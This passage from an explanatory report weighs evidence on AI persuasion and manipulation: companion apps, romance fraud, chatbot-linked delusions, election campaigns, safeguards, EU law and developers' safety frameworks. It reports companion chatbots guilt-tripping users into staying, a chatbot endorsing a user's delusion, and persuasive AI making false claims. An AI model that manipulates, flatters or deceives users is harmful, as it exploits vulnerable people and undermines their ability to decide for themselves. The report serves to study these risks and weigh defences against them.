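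Higher rank doesn't necessarily make an impersonation more effective. A foreign minister probably doesn't expect the Secretary of State to get in touch without notice, and has staff who can check, whereas an accountant expects instructions from the finance department every week. The most useful person to impersonate may therefore be someone the target already deals with, as the coworker's name in the phishing emails also suggests.

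### Standing earned through repeated contact

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the business researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies included an attempt to keep the user talking, such as a guilt-inducing remark or a hint about something they would miss. In experiments on 3,300 American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

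That multiple is so large partly because people normally send very few messages after a goodbye. The participants had only just met the chatbot, so the effect of its replies didn't depend on a long relationship. The replies worked mainly by making people curious or annoyed, and many stayed to object. This shows that a chatbot can hold someone's attention for a few more minutes, but not that it can change their beliefs. A user who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel guiltier about leaving, or might have learned to ignore its protests.

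In romance fraud, the fraudster spends weeks or months gaining someone's affection online, then asks for money or suggests an investment. Gilad Gressel and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), compared AI with human operators in conversations that lasted a week. The 22 participants trusted the AI more, and 46% of them (ten people) complied with its harmless final request, compared with 18% (four people) for the human operators. With so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller, and agreeing to something harmless is very different from sending someone your savings. But the result suggests that an AI can earn trust over several days, and it can do so with thousands of people at once.

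Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had no history of psychosis, but she was short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

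A case report like this can show what a chatbot wrote and when the patient's beliefs changed. If the chatbot repeatedly endorsed a delusion, it plausibly made her illness worse. The report can't show whether she would have become ill without the chatbot, or whether an early stage of the illness led her to talk to it for so long.

Case reports also can't show how common the problem is. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. If a billion people use chatbots, about 250,000 of them would develop it each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have discussed their delusions with a chatbot. Journalists and doctors could therefore find thousands of cases even if psychosis had not become more common, and a real increase of 5% would be too small to see in such reports.

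Developers have better data on how common these cases are, but they also have difficulty establishing the cause. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some of them would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT. To estimate the effect of chatbots, researchers would have to compare similar people who used them more and less, or compare users before and after a change in how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

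Jaidka and Ahmed cite research that suggests a plausible mechanism. In it, AI models endorsed users' actions much more often than people did, and this endorsement made users surer that they were right. In such cases the chatbot tailors its replies to the user's existing beliefs instead of promoting a particular view, and its agreement may become more persuasive as the user comes to treat it as a confidant.

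### What developers see of misuse

AI companies also publish reports on criminals and propagandists they catch using their models. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and fraudsters who posed as lawyers offering to recover money lost in earlier scams. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, offered the company's models as a tool for writing emotionally intelligent messages in romance scams.

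These reports are good evidence that people are trying to use AI this way, but much weaker evidence about whether it works, because the developer sees what the fraudster asked the model to write but usually not how the victim responded. Jaidka and Ahmed note that companies have reported covert influence campaigns that used AI to write comments and invent people but failed to attract an audience. Even when a victim loses money, the fraudster might have succeeded with an ordinary script.

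The reports also miss an unknown share of misuse. A company can't see how people use models that they run on their own computers. Czybik and colleagues used such a model for their personalised emails because they assumed a real attacker would want to avoid being noticed. A rise in reported cases could mean that misuse is growing, or that companies have become better at detecting it.

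## What limits harm outside experiments, and which safeguards fit

Experimenters pay people to talk to a persuader. Outside an experiment, the persuader has to find people, get them to reply and keep them talking, often while someone else argues the opposite. These obstacles protect large populations fairly well, but they give much less protection to a person who has been singled out.

### How a ten-point effect shrinks

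Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people and 2% of them hold a full conversation with its chatbot. If those 2,000 people move by an average of ten points on a 0–100 scale and the other 98,000 don't move, the average for the whole group moves by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points.

A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.4 points, and so would getting 4% of people to talk to it. But take-up has much more room to grow, because it could in principle rise fifty-fold, while no chatbot could move people fifty times as far on a 100-point scale.

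Even a 2% take-up may be optimistic. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a political chatbot on Meta's social networks and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 at least two. If the 73 count as full conversations, take-up was 0.9%, and a ten-point shift among them would move the average for everyone who saw the advertisement by 0.09 points.

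Competing messages and the passage of time reduce the effect further. If an opponent runs an equally good chatbot and reaches as many people, the two campaigns roughly cancel out. If only a seventh of the effect lasts for most of a year, as in the trials against human persuaders, the original 0.2 points falls to 0.03.

### The case that people overestimate AI's influence on elections

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that obstacles like these explain why the predicted AI disaster did not happen in the 2024 elections. They consider limited attention the main obstacle, because a message can't influence anyone who doesn't see it, and voters already see more political messages than they can take in. More than $15 billion went into the American elections that year.

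There is strong evidence that campaigning has little effect on voters in American general elections. A review of 40 field experiments by Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose, and nine new experiments also averaged zero. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates.

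Simon and Altay also argue that people choose what to pay attention to partly by who is offering it. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user. AI can improve the video but, in their view, can hardly make its source more trustworthy. The obvious exception is impersonation, where a message appears to come from a source people already trust. Their argument extends the weak claim about status from persuading an audience to getting one.

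Campaigns have also been slow to use AI for persuasion. Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, found after the 2024 election that most campaign teams had used AI for tasks such as drafting emails and organising events. Only a few had tried using it to talk to voters, and many staff didn't know how. Voters were cautious too. In one survey, 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7% used it to get political news.

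But slow take-up weakens the argument from 2024. If campaigns barely used AI to persuade voters, the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence of what would happen if they used it more. The experiments on advertising have a similar limit, since people can ignore 754 advertisements more easily than a conversation they have chosen to join. Simon and Altay also relied on studies in which AI was no more persuasive than the best existing messages, and newer models have since been more persuasive than skilled humans.

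Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the newer evidence and calls AI persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory. He still thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it, which seems right for mass campaigns.

### What it costs to change a mind

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuasion with recruitment included. In their survey experiment, both a chatbot and a video of a human advocate raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. Dividing the cost of each conversation or viewing by its lasting effect gives the cost of one extra supporter:

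| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because Chen and colleagues assumed the video would lose 99% of its effect on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive there. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although they acknowledge that people who came from Meta seemed less engaged than their survey participants.

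If 14% of its effect survived, the advertisement would cost about $7 per extra supporter. It would be cheaper than every chatbot method if more than about 2% survived. The study is therefore better evidence of what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot than of whether chatbots are a cheap way to persuade people. Its "persuaded voters" had changed their view of a tuition policy, not necessarily their vote.

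Cheaper AI does little to lower these costs. In the unpaid Meta campaign, running the AI accounted for about five cents of the $3.68, so making it free would have saved about 1%. A more persuasive AI would reduce costs further. In later tests by the same group, newer models raised support for the same policy by 20.3 points. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost per extra supporter would fall from $48–$74 to about $31–$47.

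Chen and colleagues doubted that a campaign could recruit enough people. They estimated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the trial's prices, that would cost roughly $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. But prices would probably rise as the campaign ran out of people willing to talk, and a university's name on the advertisements may have made people more likely to respond.

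However, recruitment costs nothing when people already use the chatbot. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users discussed some political question with it in a given week, that would be 8 million conversations. An outsider would have to spend about $29 million on advertising to get that many, at the price of the unpaid Meta campaign. The company that runs the chatbot would pay nothing for them, and neither would anyone who could secretly change its instructions.

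Simon and Altay reply that no AI company had announced plans to let political parties reach users this way, and that doing so would bring legal challenges and annoy users. This is somewhat reassuring about paid political messages, but less so about a company that wants to promote its own views.

In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan think the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI messages rather than from how persuasive each one is. A network of automated accounts can make a view look popular, which might influence people who would never talk to a political chatbot. They mention a China-based operation that used AI to write posts on both sides of divisive issues. This is evidence of an attempt to influence people, but the posts still had to compete for attention with everything else online.

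### Why the average is no comfort to a single target

The average in the worked example would also rise by 0.2 points if 200 people moved from the bottom of the scale to the top and nobody else moved. Even with such a small average change, each of those 200 people could be severely harmed.

Someone who wants to influence one particular person needs only one reply, and can keep trying. If each approach had a 2% chance of starting a conversation, fifty independent approaches would have a 64% chance of starting at least one. Real approaches aren't independent, because a person who has ignored ten messages will probably ignore the eleventh, but the persuader can try to get around this by changing the name, the subject or the app.

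Fraudsters can also spend more on each target than political campaigns, which can't spend thousands of dollars per voter. The fraud against Arup brought in about $25 million by deceiving one employee. For a payoff that large, fraudsters could spend $100,000 on a single target and expect a profit if their chance of success was above 0.4%.

Competing messages also protect an individual less than they protect an electorate. A party can't stop voters from hearing its opponents, but a fraudster can ask a victim to keep quiet, and someone who confides only in a companion chatbot may hear no other opinion. The chatbot's messages also don't have to compete for attention, because the user opens the app.

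### Safeguards for each route of influence

A call-back is the natural safeguard against fraudsters who borrow someone else's standing by impersonating them. An employee who gets an unusual request for money phones the supposed sender on a number the employee already had. This works however good the fake voice is, as long as the fraudster doesn't control that number. Call-backs should be mandatory for large payments, since a persuasive fraudster will give a convincing reason why there is no time for one. The phishing trials didn't test call-backs, so the case for them rests on how the fraud works rather than on measured results.

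Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI corrects a mistake about identity, which matters a great deal to someone who thinks she is falling in love with a man she met online, but it is weak protection against arguments. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it admitted to being an AI or claimed to be human, and the results were much the same in two of the larger label experiments. Hinds and colleagues add that people may know that AI text exists and still take fluency and detail as signs of expertise.

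Limits on personal data would do more against fraud than against political persuasion, where such data adds very little. Based on the German phishing trial, limiting attackers to generic emails might prevent about two-fifths of clicks. Hiding the names of colleagues and current projects is probably the most useful step.

Such limits can't stop a chatbot from learning about someone in conversation. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which GPT-4 and similar models guessed people's location and occupation from their public posts. They also point out that campaigns' data is often incomplete or out of date, which makes tailoring less effective even where the law allows it.

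Accuracy requirements apply to persuasion that relies on making many claims. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 claims per conversation. If 30% were false, as in the most persuasive of the British conversations, removing them would leave 26. Each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points, so the AI's effect would fall by about 1.3 points out of 12.9. An accuracy rule would therefore remove false claims without making the AI much less persuasive. A persuader could also still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

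Simon and Altay hope that AI persuades best when the evidence is on its side. They note that a chatbot that reduced belief in false conspiracy theories did not reduce belief in a true one, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. But in the 2026 study of theories that people were unsure about, AI raised belief about as well as it lowered it, so any advantage that truth gives a persuader is not enough to rely on.

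### The European Union's rules

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some forms of manipulation outright. Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but only where a technique does all of the following:

- It materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
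- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* confirms that the rule applies only when all these conditions are met. A company can break the rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A separate ban, in force from the same date, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

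These bans seem to fit harm to individuals better than mass persuasion. A chatbot that used deception to talk a lonely pensioner out of her savings would probably meet every condition. One that moved thousands of voters by a point or two with invented statistics might not, because it would be hard to show that any of them decided differently or suffered significant harm. Criminals will ignore the law, so it mainly affects companies that sell chatbots openly.

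The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes that the Commission's guidance on these duties, published in July, is not binding.

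*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that it did not postpone the transparency duties as a whole. The practices the regulation added to Article 5 concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

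Marking AI-generated content helps platforms and investigators more than the person being deceived. Someone on a video call can't see a machine-readable mark, and a fraudster who runs his own software doesn't have to add one.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI have committed to

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm on a severe scale as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

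If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must review a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model to the public. Possible safeguards include monitoring, verifying users and closing accounts. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

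The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The April version added lower warning levels for some other dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. The threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm, so a model could help defraud many people without reaching it.

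By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the dangers the company tracks under its policy for preparing for severe risks. In the policy's first version, the highest level of persuasion risk described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interests. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

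OpenAI tracks a risk under the new version of its Preparedness Framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that even if society needs to respond, OpenAI isn't excused from responding too. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

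OpenAI's position is easier to defend for election messages, whose effects are small across a population and mostly fade, than for a chatbot's influence over its regular users, who don't have to be recruited and may hear from it every day. The ban on campaigning restricts what customers do with the model, but it doesn't measure how much the model could influence those users. Trials can now measure that, at least for single conversations, so difficulty of measurement is no longer a good reason to leave persuasion out.
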